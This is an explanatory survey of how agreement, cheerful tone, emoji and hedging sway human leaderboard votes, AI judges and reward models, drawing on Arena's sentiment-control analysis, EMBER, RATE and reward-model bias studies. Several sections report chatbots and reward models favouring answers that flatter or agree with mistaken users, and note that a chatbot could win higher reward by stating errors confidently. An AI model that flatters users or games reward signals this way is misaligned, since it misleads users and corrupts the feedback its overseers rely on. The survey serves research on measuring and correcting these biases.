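A chatbot should agree with a user who is right. If most users' claims are correct, raters who care only about accuracy will usually choose the answer that agrees, and a regression may then show an apparent preference for agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent this by including truthfulness as a separate feature, but they relied on GPT-4 to assess it, so their control is only as accurate as those assessments.

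An experiment can separate the two motives if it includes users who are right and users who are wrong. Let a be the value that raters place on agreement and c the value they place on correctness, both in log-odds. When an answer that agrees with the user competes with one that disagrees, the probability that it wins is

σ(a + c) if the user is right

σ(a − c) if the user is wrong

Suppose the agreeing answer wins 80% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum gives the weight on agreement, a = 0.49, and half their difference gives the weight on correctness, c = 0.90. These raters value correctness more, but if two answers were equally correct, they would still choose the agreeing one 62% of the time. A study that included only mistaken users would find that the agreeing answer usually loses and could miss this preference.

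Every user in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test is mistaken. The same is true of Cheng and colleagues' story experiments if the forum's verdicts are correct. Both can show that an answer that agrees with the user sometimes gets a higher rating than a better answer, but neither can measure a and c separately.

Questions of opinion often have no correct answer, but researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, told once from each person's side. The hard version cleared both narrators of blame in 62.7% of the conflicts, the default in 24.6% and the objective version in 19.4%. Sometimes neither person is at fault, so a rate above zero doesn't prove sycophancy, but such cases can't explain the large differences between versions.

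Even when the truth is uncertain, a user's opinion can be evidence. Someone who has spent a week negotiating with a supplier may know something about how the talks will end. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a language model's probability estimates when the prompt contains no opinion, an unnamed person's prediction, or the same prediction from the user. Suppose the estimates are 60%, 70% and 82%. The 10-point rise from 60% to 70% can be a reasonable response to another opinion, but the further 12 points appear only because the opinion is the user's.

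The method can err in both directions. Users may know more about their own situation than an unnamed person does, in which case some of the 12 points are justified. Mentioning only one outside opinion can also hint that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues point out, so some of the first 10 points may already be sycophancy. They found that models shifted further towards the user's opinion across three kinds of prediction and judgment. This sometimes made the models' estimates more rational by accident, because some models otherwise respond too little to evidence.

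A model's response to an objection should also depend on how strong its original answer was. Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most models with further training gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of, which is hard to defend as learning from the user.

These last tests measure what chatbots do, but the comparison in *BASIL* could be adapted to raters. Researchers could ask people to choose between two answers about a claim, one that agrees with it and one that doesn't, and attribute the claim to the rater in half the cases and to a stranger in the rest. Both halves would use the same answers, so length and accuracy would not differ, and any extra votes for the agreeing answer when the claim was the rater's own would measure the preference for being agreed with.

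## Friendly tone and emoji in chatbot leaderboard votes

A friendly tone is easier to separate from content than agreement is, because a chatbot can open with "Great question!" or add a row of emoji without changing its claims. By early 2025, newer chatbots on Arena had begun to sound more emotional than earlier ones. That April, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues tried to measure whether this won votes. They added tone and emoji to Arena's existing controls for length and markdown, and called the result sentiment control.

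### Arena's five tone labels

Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five labels. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter, so a calm answer about a war should still count as neutral. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an older copy of the same post, includes an example of each label.

| Label | Definition given to Gemini | Arena's example |
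|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Extremely enthusiastic, excited, very cheerful | Names the owner of a Doberman, with emoji and trivia |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful | Offers to help find a technical term |
| Neutral | Calm, factual, minimal emotion | Tries to write a sentence in which each word is one letter longer |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical | Tells the user that a detail in a riddle was unnecessary |
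| Very negative | Strongly dismissive, angry, sarcastic | Calls a question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge nonsense |

Arena counted emoji separately. The regression estimated the effects of tone, emoji, length and markdown together with the strength of each chatbot. A second version left out length and markdown.

| Feature | Coefficient, all terms | Win probability, from 50% | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
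|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | 49.9% | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 50.7% | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 50.4% | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | 49.4% | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | 48.9% | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 49.9% | 0.0008 |

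The win probabilities are based on the assumption that Arena scaled every feature as LMSYS did in 2024, with one unit equal to one standard deviation. On that scale, length counts about eight times as much as a very positive tone, which counts about as much as headers.

### What a cheerful answer gains

A standard deviation is an awkward unit for a label, which an answer either has or doesn't have. LMSYS described its scaling for counts such as tokens and list items, and Arena does not explain in its post how the scaling applies to labels. If Arena used the same formula, the "very positive" feature is 1 when only answer A has the label, −1 when only answer B has it, and 0 otherwise. The feature is usually 0, so its standard deviation is much less than 1, and switching an answer to a very positive tone changes the feature by several standard deviations.

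Suppose that 10% of answers are very positive, 50% are neutral, and the tones of the two answers in a pair are unrelated. These shares are invented, because Arena didn't publish the real ones. The standard deviation of a label with share p is √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.42 for very positive and 0.71 for neutral. When a very positive answer meets a neutral one, both features come into play, and the advantage in log-odds is

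0.0285 / 0.42 + 0.0258 / 0.71 ≈ 0.10

The very positive answer would then win 52.6% of the time against a neutral answer of the same length and layout from an equally strong chatbot. If only 2% of answers were very positive, it would win 54.5% of the time. A cheerful tone therefore seems to help only a little.

The votes determine only the differences between tone coefficients, so the sign of a single coefficient does not show whether voters reward or penalise that tone. Each answer has exactly one label, so the five features, before standardisation, always add up to zero. Adding the same amount to the effect of every label therefore changes no prediction, and the same is true of the chatbots' strengths. Arena concludes that voters penalise neutral answers, but the votes fit equally well with no penalty for neutral answers and a larger reward for positive ones.

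Controlling for length and markdown reduced the coefficient for very positive tone by 32% and the one for neutral tone by 44%. The advantage of very positive over neutral answers therefore shrank by between 32% and 44%, whatever the real shares of the labels are. Very positive answers were evidently longer or more heavily formatted on average, and part of their apparent appeal came from that.

With tone in the model, the emoji coefficient was slightly below zero in both versions, and too small to matter in practice. Emoji may still affect voters, because Gemini probably labelled some answers very positive for their emoji, in which case the tone terms include part of any effect of emoji. A version with emoji but without tone would have helped to test this, but Arena didn't publish one. The count may also be too crude. As with list items, the 2024 formula gives one emoji and thirty the same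 value when the other answer has none, so if voters like one emoji but dislike thirty, the two effects could cancel out.

A chatbot can also rise in the ranking while using fewer emoji. OpenAI listed "Fewer emojis" among the improvements in a March 2025 GPT-4o update, and the updated model reached second place on Arena, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models. OpenAI also listed better coding and better handling of complicated instructions, so we can't tell from the ranking what voters thought of the reduced use of emoji.

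### Why the raw win rates look larger

Arena also published win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, far more often than would be expected from the coefficients.

| Tone of the answer | Against very negative | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
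| Very positive | 57.0% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | – |
| Positive | 59.7% | 70.7% | 58.6% | – | 45.0% |
| Neutral | 46.0% | 63.9% | – | 41.4% | 36.3% |
| Negative | 35.2% | – | 36.1% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| Very negative | – | 64.8% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 43.0% |

Arena did not adjust these win rates for length, markdown or the strength of the chatbots. The examples in its post suggest how much length could matter, since the very positive answer has about 300 words and the very negative one has 41. Strength could matter as much, because if the more expressive chatbots were also newer and better, they would have won many of these votes in any tone. A gap of about 100 leaderboard points would produce a 64% win rate by itself.

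Very negative answers break the pattern by beating both negative and neutral ones. Arena attributes this to some users asking for rudeness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarding the chatbot that complies. That is plausible, but Arena didn't test it by separating those prompts from the rest. It also didn't publish the number of votes behind each figure, and very negative answers are probably rare.

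Differences in quality could explain some of the same pattern. In Arena's example of a negative answer, the user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot complains about the wording and then answers seven, when the correct answer is one. The very negative example is blunt about Egypt and the bridge, but correct, so a voter who cared only about accuracy would prefer it to the negative one. These are single examples, and the neutral one also fails at its task, so they can't show how often tone and quality go together. But they show that a label can reflect quality even though Gemini was instructed to consider only tone. Refusals may add to the problem, because Gemini could reasonably call a curt refusal slightly dismissive, and voters on Arena strongly dislike refusals.

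Arena acknowledges that positivity may correlate with quality. Researchers could check this by repeating the regression on questions with known answers and adding a term for correctness.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Sentiment control appeared in the same month as a dispute over a chatbot that suited Arena's voters unusually well. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models, it advertised that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place (announcement reproduced by Willison). Malik (2025) pointed out in *Meta Fudging Facts Again* that this was not the version Meta had released to the public.

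Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to change its policies and test the public version too.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name. Readers of the leaderboard still had no indication that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

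A friendly tone explains at most part of the experimental Maverick's high rank. In the comparisons Arena released, it consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers and often used emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta may also have changed things that a reader of the answers wouldn't notice. When Arena controlled for length, markdown, tone and emoji together, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose, which supports a mixed explanation. The adjustment may have been too small, because the regression can count a chatbot's habitual enthusiasm as part of its strength.

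The experimental version of Maverick remained popular in later votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, includes an example ranking based on about 140,000 votes, without style control. The experimental Maverick is ninth, 57 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would be expected to beat it only 58% of the time. The public version did much worse on Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, where it ranked last of 13 chatbots without style controls and tied for 12th with style controls. The two leaderboards have different voters and compare different chatbots, so the ranks aren't directly comparable.

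*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, the month of the Maverick dispute, describes undisclosed private testing on Arena and selective reporting of the scores. It also argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some companies overfit to the leaderboard. A company that tests several variants in private and publishes only the best one will tend to choose the variant whose style voters like, so its chatbot can end up cheerful even if the company didn't set out to make it so.

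### Human-like wording and the HumT score

Friendly answers often sound more human, but voters don't always prefer answers that do. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured human-like tone in several large preference datasets and found slightly less of it in the answers people chose than in the ones they rejected.

Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to estimate whether a piece of text is more likely to come from a person or a thing. For a text s,

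HumT(s) = log [ P("He said s" or "She said s") / P("It said s") ]

"Hello!" has a positive score because GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a human speaker, while a string of computer code has a negative score. The score uses only the first 300 characters of an answer, so opening pleasantries have a large effect on it. Four annotators' judgments of which text samples sounded human agreed reasonably well with the score.

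Across five datasets, the preferred answers had lower HumT scores on average than the rejected answers to the same prompts. The difference was largest in PRISM, where the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like (average scores of 0.04 and 0.08). For greetings, where people may well prefer a friendly reply to a curt one, the preferred answers were instead 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

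One of the five datasets consists of early votes from Chatbot Arena, where positive answers later did better. Human-like tone differs from cheerfulness, so the results conflict less than they seem to. For example, a chatbot that answers "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" when asked for the capital of Malawi sounds human and unsure. The correlation between HumT and a similar score for warmth was only 0.45. But the preferred answers also scored lower on warmth, so some conflict remains.

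Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky compared answers to the same prompt but did not adjust for length, markdown or which chatbot wrote the answer, which may explain why voters seemed to prefer less human-like answers. In one of their examples, a weak early chatbot that says it is 30 years old loses to one that says it is an AI. The voter may have objected to the false claim. They also found that less human-like texts tended to have more words, which voters like. Arena's regression adjusts for these factors, so it is a better guide to whether a cheerful tone wins votes at equal length, but it offers little evidence about human-like wording in general.

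Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human and asked people to compare it with the original. Three people judged each pair of answers to 500 prompts on which the two models clearly differed in tone. The less human-like answer won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some people chose the original because it was "friendly" or "engaging". Others found it "too friendly", or disliked an AI claiming to be sorry. Many of those who chose the less human-like answers found them clearer and less wordy, so this experiment, too, changed more than tone.

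### Experiments on warmth

Newer experiments keep the content more constant, but most measure trust or satisfaction instead of votes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. One group saw versions of the neutral answers that the chatbot had rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", use emotional words and emoji, and end with a friendly offer to continue. In both groups, half of the answers were wrong and participants could look things up elsewhere.

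When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its tone was warm. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of agreement to 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 80%. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance on incorrect answers. But the estimate for correct answers was nearly the same, at 0.66, and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong, though the effect across all answers was also not significant (p = 0.077). The warm answers had extra sentences at the beginning and end, so length could have contributed, and the design can't separate the effect of emoji from that of the wording.

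In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people looked for an embassy on a map with help from a friendly or a direct chatbot, both of which followed the same route. On a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, the friendly chatbot scored 101.9 and the direct one 95.9, a small to moderate effect. The effect is partly built into the questionnaire, which asks whether the chatbot let people know that they were communicating well, as friendly chatbots are likely to do. Ratings of how much the chatbot had helped did not differ significantly.

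People who used the friendly chatbot also found the embassy more often (76% compared with 62%). Tone may not explain the difference, because the friendly chatbot also repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned landmarks. A separate group that had written directions instead of a chatbot did best.

When researchers vary a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, competence affects trust more. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising competence from minimal to medium increased trust by 1.97 points, while the same step in warmth increased it by 0.54. Raising warmth from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. If votes follow the same pattern, a developer would gain some votes by making a cold chatbot moderately warm, but few by making it warmer still.

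In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots with a pessimistic attitude scored slightly lower than optimistic ones, by 0.22 points for trust and 0.37 points for competence. This fits the poor results of negative answers on Arena, but pessimism can change a chatbot's advice as well as its tone.

### Experiments on emoji

None of these experiments asks people to choose between the same answer with and without emoji. The nearest evidence about chatbots is *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which studies a benchmark in which people rate the emoji that language models produce. Each additional emoji raised the rating by 0.159 points on average. The best and worst of eight leading models were only 0.341 points apart, so about two more emoji would have closed the gap. When the researchers compared outputs with equal numbers of emoji, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

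The three annotators behind that average disagreed. One gave 0.329 points per extra emoji, another gave 0.085, and the third showed no significant preference. The task was also specifically about emoji, so the result shouldn't be applied to questions about tax or medicine. Still, the disagreement shows that an average can depend on who votes, and nationality may be one factor. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Americans disliked emoji from mental health chatbots, while Chinese users accepted the chatbots whatever their style.

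Research on messages between people suggests why emoji might bring no overall advantage. The Star's *Chatting without emojis makes you appear less close, research shows* (2025) reports an experiment in which emoji made the sender seem more responsive, which increased feelings of closeness, but didn't significantly affect how likeable the sender seemed. Nautilus' *This Is How People Who Use Emojis at Work Are Perceived* (2026) describes a workplace experiment in which people rated senders as more competent when their messages had no emoji. If voters react to chatbots the same way, emoji could make an answer seem friendlier but less competent, and the two effects could roughly cancel out in Arena's count.

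## Whether AI judges and reward models share these preferences

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers use AI judges and reward models for much of the comparing. These models could lack people's tone preferences, share them or have stronger ones. Results for older judges are mixed. GPT-4-Turbo gave errors more weight than Arena's voters did, but AlpacaEval's judge probably overvalued length.

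Whether AI judges and reward models share these preferences depends on the tone and the model. Most of the models tested penalise hedges, and some AI judges favour agreement with the user more than people do. Confident wording rarely misleads the best AI judges of 2026 on factual questions.

### Hedged and emphatic answers in front of AI judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether adding expressions of certainty or uncertainty to an answer changes an AI judge's verdict. The researchers used the 20 hedges and 20 expressions of certainty that chatbots produce most often, such as "I'm not sure" and "I am confident". They had GPT-4o insert the phrases without changing the meaning, then checked the results by hand.

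In one part of EMBER, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction and has to pick the correct one. For example, one answer converts 5 seconds to 5,000 milliseconds and the other to 500. The table shows how often five judges chose correctly across 823 such pairs, averaged over both answer orders.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct answer hedged | Correct answer emphatic | Wrong answer hedged | Wrong answer emphatic |
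|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 94.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 95.1% |

Adding either hedges or overstatement to the correct answer made all five judges less likely to choose it, and adding them to the wrong answer made the judges more likely to choose correctly. Hedges had a larger effect than overstatement in every case. A preference for longer answers can't explain these effects, because both additions make an answer longer.

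The stronger judges seem barely affected by hedging partly because one answer in each pair is clearly wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 5 points when the correct answer was hedged, but that is a drop of 0.61 in log-odds. If the drop in log-odds were the same for two equally good answers, the hedged one would win only 35% of the time.

With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%, so developers who relied on this judge would have ranked the weaker chatbot far above the stronger one.

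The other part of EMBER gives the judge a reference answer and asks whether a chatbot's answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 91.2% when emphatic and 73.7% when hedged. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers (88.5%) than of the plain ones (86.5%). Some of the hedges, such as "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", are so strong that a strict grader could reasonably treat an answer that begins with one as no answer.

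People did not grade that strictly. Nine people, three for each version, marked 100 of these answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But they too had the reference answer and only had to check for a match, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that people penalise hedges when they choose freely between two answers.

### Confident wrong answers and the judges of 2026

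Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 factual questions to test three judges newer than those in EMBER. A language model rewrote the wrong answer to each question in confident language ("It is definitively established that") and the correct answer in hesitant language ("It is possible that"). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

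Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges were right before the rewriting, so the size of the tone effect is unknown. Confident wording misled Claude Opus 4.6 on at most 1% of the questions and the other two judges on at most about 7% or 8%. The questions also have clear answers, so a judge can choose by correctness instead of tone. The test doesn't show how tone would affect the same judge's choice between two equally good pieces of advice.

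Warning the judges about confident phrasing raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 96.0% and Gemma 4's to 96.4%, cutting their mistakes by about half. Tone may not have caused all of those mistakes, because the confident answer was wrong in every pair. A warned judge could score higher by picking the hesitant answer whenever the correct one was unclear, without getting any better at judging.

Invented evidence misled these judges much more than confident wording did. When the wrong answer cited made-up studies and institutions, accuracy was 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4. A fake citation sounds authoritative, but it also adds a false claim, so the effect is only partly due to tone.

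The effect of confidence also depends on the judge's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers more assertive shifted the probability of the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt. The shift was 8 to 14 points with the most susceptible prompting method and no more than 2 points with the least susceptible. Developers who use the same judge model with different prompts may therefore get different results about tone.

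### How reward models score hedges

Reward models could inherit a dislike of hedges from the preference votes in their training data. *Relying on the Unreliable* looked for this dislike in four public datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%), so the raters evidently did not favor them. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

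These differences are small, and the researchers didn't adjust them for length or accuracy. The reward model's own preferences were much stronger. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with short replies based on 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means that the plain reply would be preferred to the hedged one 99.7% of the time. The ranking is the same as in EMBER. Short trivia replies are unlike most of the training data, so the gap may be smaller for longer answers.

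That reward model is from 2023, but newer ones still penalise hedges. *One Bias After Another* tested it alongside four others that were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". On average, accuracy fell by 22.6% when the correct answer began with the hedge.

All five reward models scored plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong answers. Favoring the plain version is reasonable when the answer is correct, but harder to defend when it is wrong, because a hedge at least warns the reader. A chatbot trained against these models would get higher scores by stating its mistakes without hedging. The researchers also had each reward model choose a label of low, medium or high confidence for an answer. Its choice correlated only weakly with whether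 it had picked the correct answer, with correlations from about 0 to 0.35.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Adding a fixed phrase works for hedges, but friendliness or flattery usually requires a language model to rewrite the whole answer. Such models tend to make other changes too, even when told not to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel many of these accidental changes by rewriting each answer twice. Here is how the method would work on a hedged answer with a missing apostrophe:

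1. The original answer is "Boiling probably doesnt remove nitrate from tap water."
2. A language model removes the hedge, with instructions to change nothing else. It returns "Boiling doesn't remove nitrate from tap water", and has corrected the apostrophe as well.
3. The same language model puts a hedge back into its own version, which gives "Boiling probably doesn't remove nitrate from tap water."
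4. The reward model scores the two rewrites. The score of the hedged rewrite minus the score of the unhedged one is the estimated effect of the hedge, which the researchers average over many answers.

If the researchers compared the original with the first rewrite, they would count the reward for correct punctuation as part of the penalty for hedging. Both rewrites have the apostrophe, so comparing them excludes the effect of that correction. If the original has no hedge, the language model adds one first and then removes it.

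Reber and colleagues tested this by varying whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel had no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowered the score by 2 points.

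RATE assumes that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos meets this condition because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changes in length often don't, because making an answer friendlier usually adds words and making it less friendly usually removes them, so the two rewrites will still differ in length. RATE also assumes that an accidental change affects the score by the same amount whatever the tone. It therefore doesn't replace controls for length and markdown.

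Several leading reward models looked far more sensitive to length, and less sensitive to positive sentiment, in a simple comparison of answers with and without each property than they did under RATE. The sentiment result is weak evidence about cheerful tone, because GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a film review by turning "the worst movie" into "the best movie", which changes the reviewer's opinion.

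### Models and people on the same matched pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare models' preferences directly with people's. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the human preference. For vagueness, the researchers were the three judges because the questions needed expert knowledge.

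Four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data also judged the pairs. The table shows how often the reward models and the people chose the version with more of the feature. The last two columns show how much retraining the reward models to penalize the feature changed how often they disagreed with the human majority.

| Feature | Reward models | People | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
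|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far lower | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The reward models favored structure as people did and roughly matched them on sycophancy, but they favored length, jargon and vague answers much more than people did. The training data may explain part of the difference for jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the raters behind that data chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany expertise in real answers, but in a matched pair it only makes the text harder to read.

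The AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. This gap is too large to be chance, but length may explain part of it. The rewriting instructions for sycophancy didn't ask for equal length, and the same judges also favoured longer answers more than people did.

The human result for sycophancy is hard to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 74.1% agreement, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. This implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the pairs, while random choices would have made them unanimous on 25%. The raters either had no consistent preference or had opposite ones, so a model could hardly have matched the majority on individual pairs. The raters were also judging replies to other people's opinions,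 such as the view that modern art is lazy. Someone who held the opinion might have liked the agreeable answer more.

To retrain the reward model, the researchers found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected answer, and the reward model learned to prefer the chosen answer to this new version. Retraining on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models almost didn't change.

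Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. The intervals for the other three biases include zero, and the estimates suggest that sycophancy and structure got slightly worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. The design may also limit what the models learn, because the answer had already lost its comparison before GPT-4o rewrote it to add flattery. A reward model can therefore often rank the pair correctly without detecting the flattery.

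### Agreement with users who are right and wrong

*One Bias After Another* also tested reward models with both correct and incorrect users, so its results can separate a preference for agreement from a preference for correctness. The researchers selected questions that a reward model could answer and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the reward model then preferred the user's suggestion. The last two columns apply the earlier formula, where a is the weight on agreement and c is the weight on correctness, both in log-odds.

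| Reward model | User right | User wrong | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 0.99 | 2.16 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 2.93 | 2.59 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% | 0.48 | −0.07 |

The weights are rough because the formula assumes two possible answers and these questions had more, but they still separate two kinds of failure. The AllenAI model gives correctness a large weight but agreement a larger one, so it chose answers that agreed with mistaken users more often than not. The old OpenAssistant model gives agreement only a modest weight, but correctness hardly affected its choice once the user had made a suggestion. All five models had already picked the right answer to these questions when there was no suggestion.

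*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the test from questions with short, checkable answers to full replies. For each prompt, it compares 64 replies that agree with a user's misconception with 64 that correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on a significant portion of the prompts. Averaging over 64 replies makes the result less likely to depend on the wording of any one reply.

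Replacing human voters with an AI that follows written principles doesn't necessarily remove the preference for sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list, and the weight on sycophancy was positive.

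### Friendliness and the priorities of different judges

There is less evidence on whether models favor a friendly tone. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), emotional cues moved judges' scores by no more than 0.34 points on any of nine benchmarks, while a cue about what most others believed moved them by up to 2.46. Yin and colleagues tested three judges for a preference for positively framed answers, and the judges chose correctly between 78.9% and 86.4% of the time. They were less accurate than with confident wording, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that positive framing misleads judges more than confidence does.

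*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of existing answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, including hedging, assertiveness and friendliness. This design can show whether judges disagree because they rate the attributes differently or because they give them different weight.

Judges mostly agreed about tone, even when they chose different winners. In those cases, two judges agreed 92.7% of the time on which answer hedged more, 87.7% on which was more assertive and 87.5% on which was friendlier, but only 64.3% on which was more factually accurate. These rates exclude comparisons in which a judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed, so they cover the clearer cases, which for hedging were about a fifth of the total.

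Cao and colleagues then used a regression like those for human votes to estimate how much each attribute counted in the overall choices of each of 19 judges. The weights differed between judges by more than chance for 85 of the 87 attributes. Friendliness was one of the two exceptions, so there is no sign that some of these judges reward it more than others. The judges did differ on empathy. Gemma 3 27B weighted it above correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

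AI judges don't all prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model preferred concise ones. A length adjustment fitted to one judge may therefore be wrong for another, which would distort the estimated preference for any tone that makes answers longer or shorter.

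## Correcting for tone in rankings and training

A leaderboard could remove the effect of tone the way it removes the effect of length, by adding a term to the regression. Arena tried this with sentiment control in April 2025 but doesn't seem to have adopted it in its default ranking. Leaderboards have good reason to be careful, because a confident tone can also be a sign that an answer is right.

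### What Arena's default ranking adjusts for in late 2026

The default text ranking adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text, the four features that LMSYS introduced in 2024. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a public changelog has recorded all changes to the ranking method since July 2025. As of 26 October 2026, the changelog listed no new term for tone or emoji. It doesn't cover May and June 2025, so a change in those two months is possible.

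Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) mentions that tone, like formatting and length, might lead people to choose an answer full of mistakes. The page presents style control as a response to that worry, but doesn't list tone among the features the control measures.

| Feature | Default text ranking in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Length, headers, lists, bold text | Adjusted for |
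| Left-hand position, same company as earlier turns | Adjusted for in votes from ordinary chats |
| Sentiment and emoji | Tested in April 2025, no sign of adoption |
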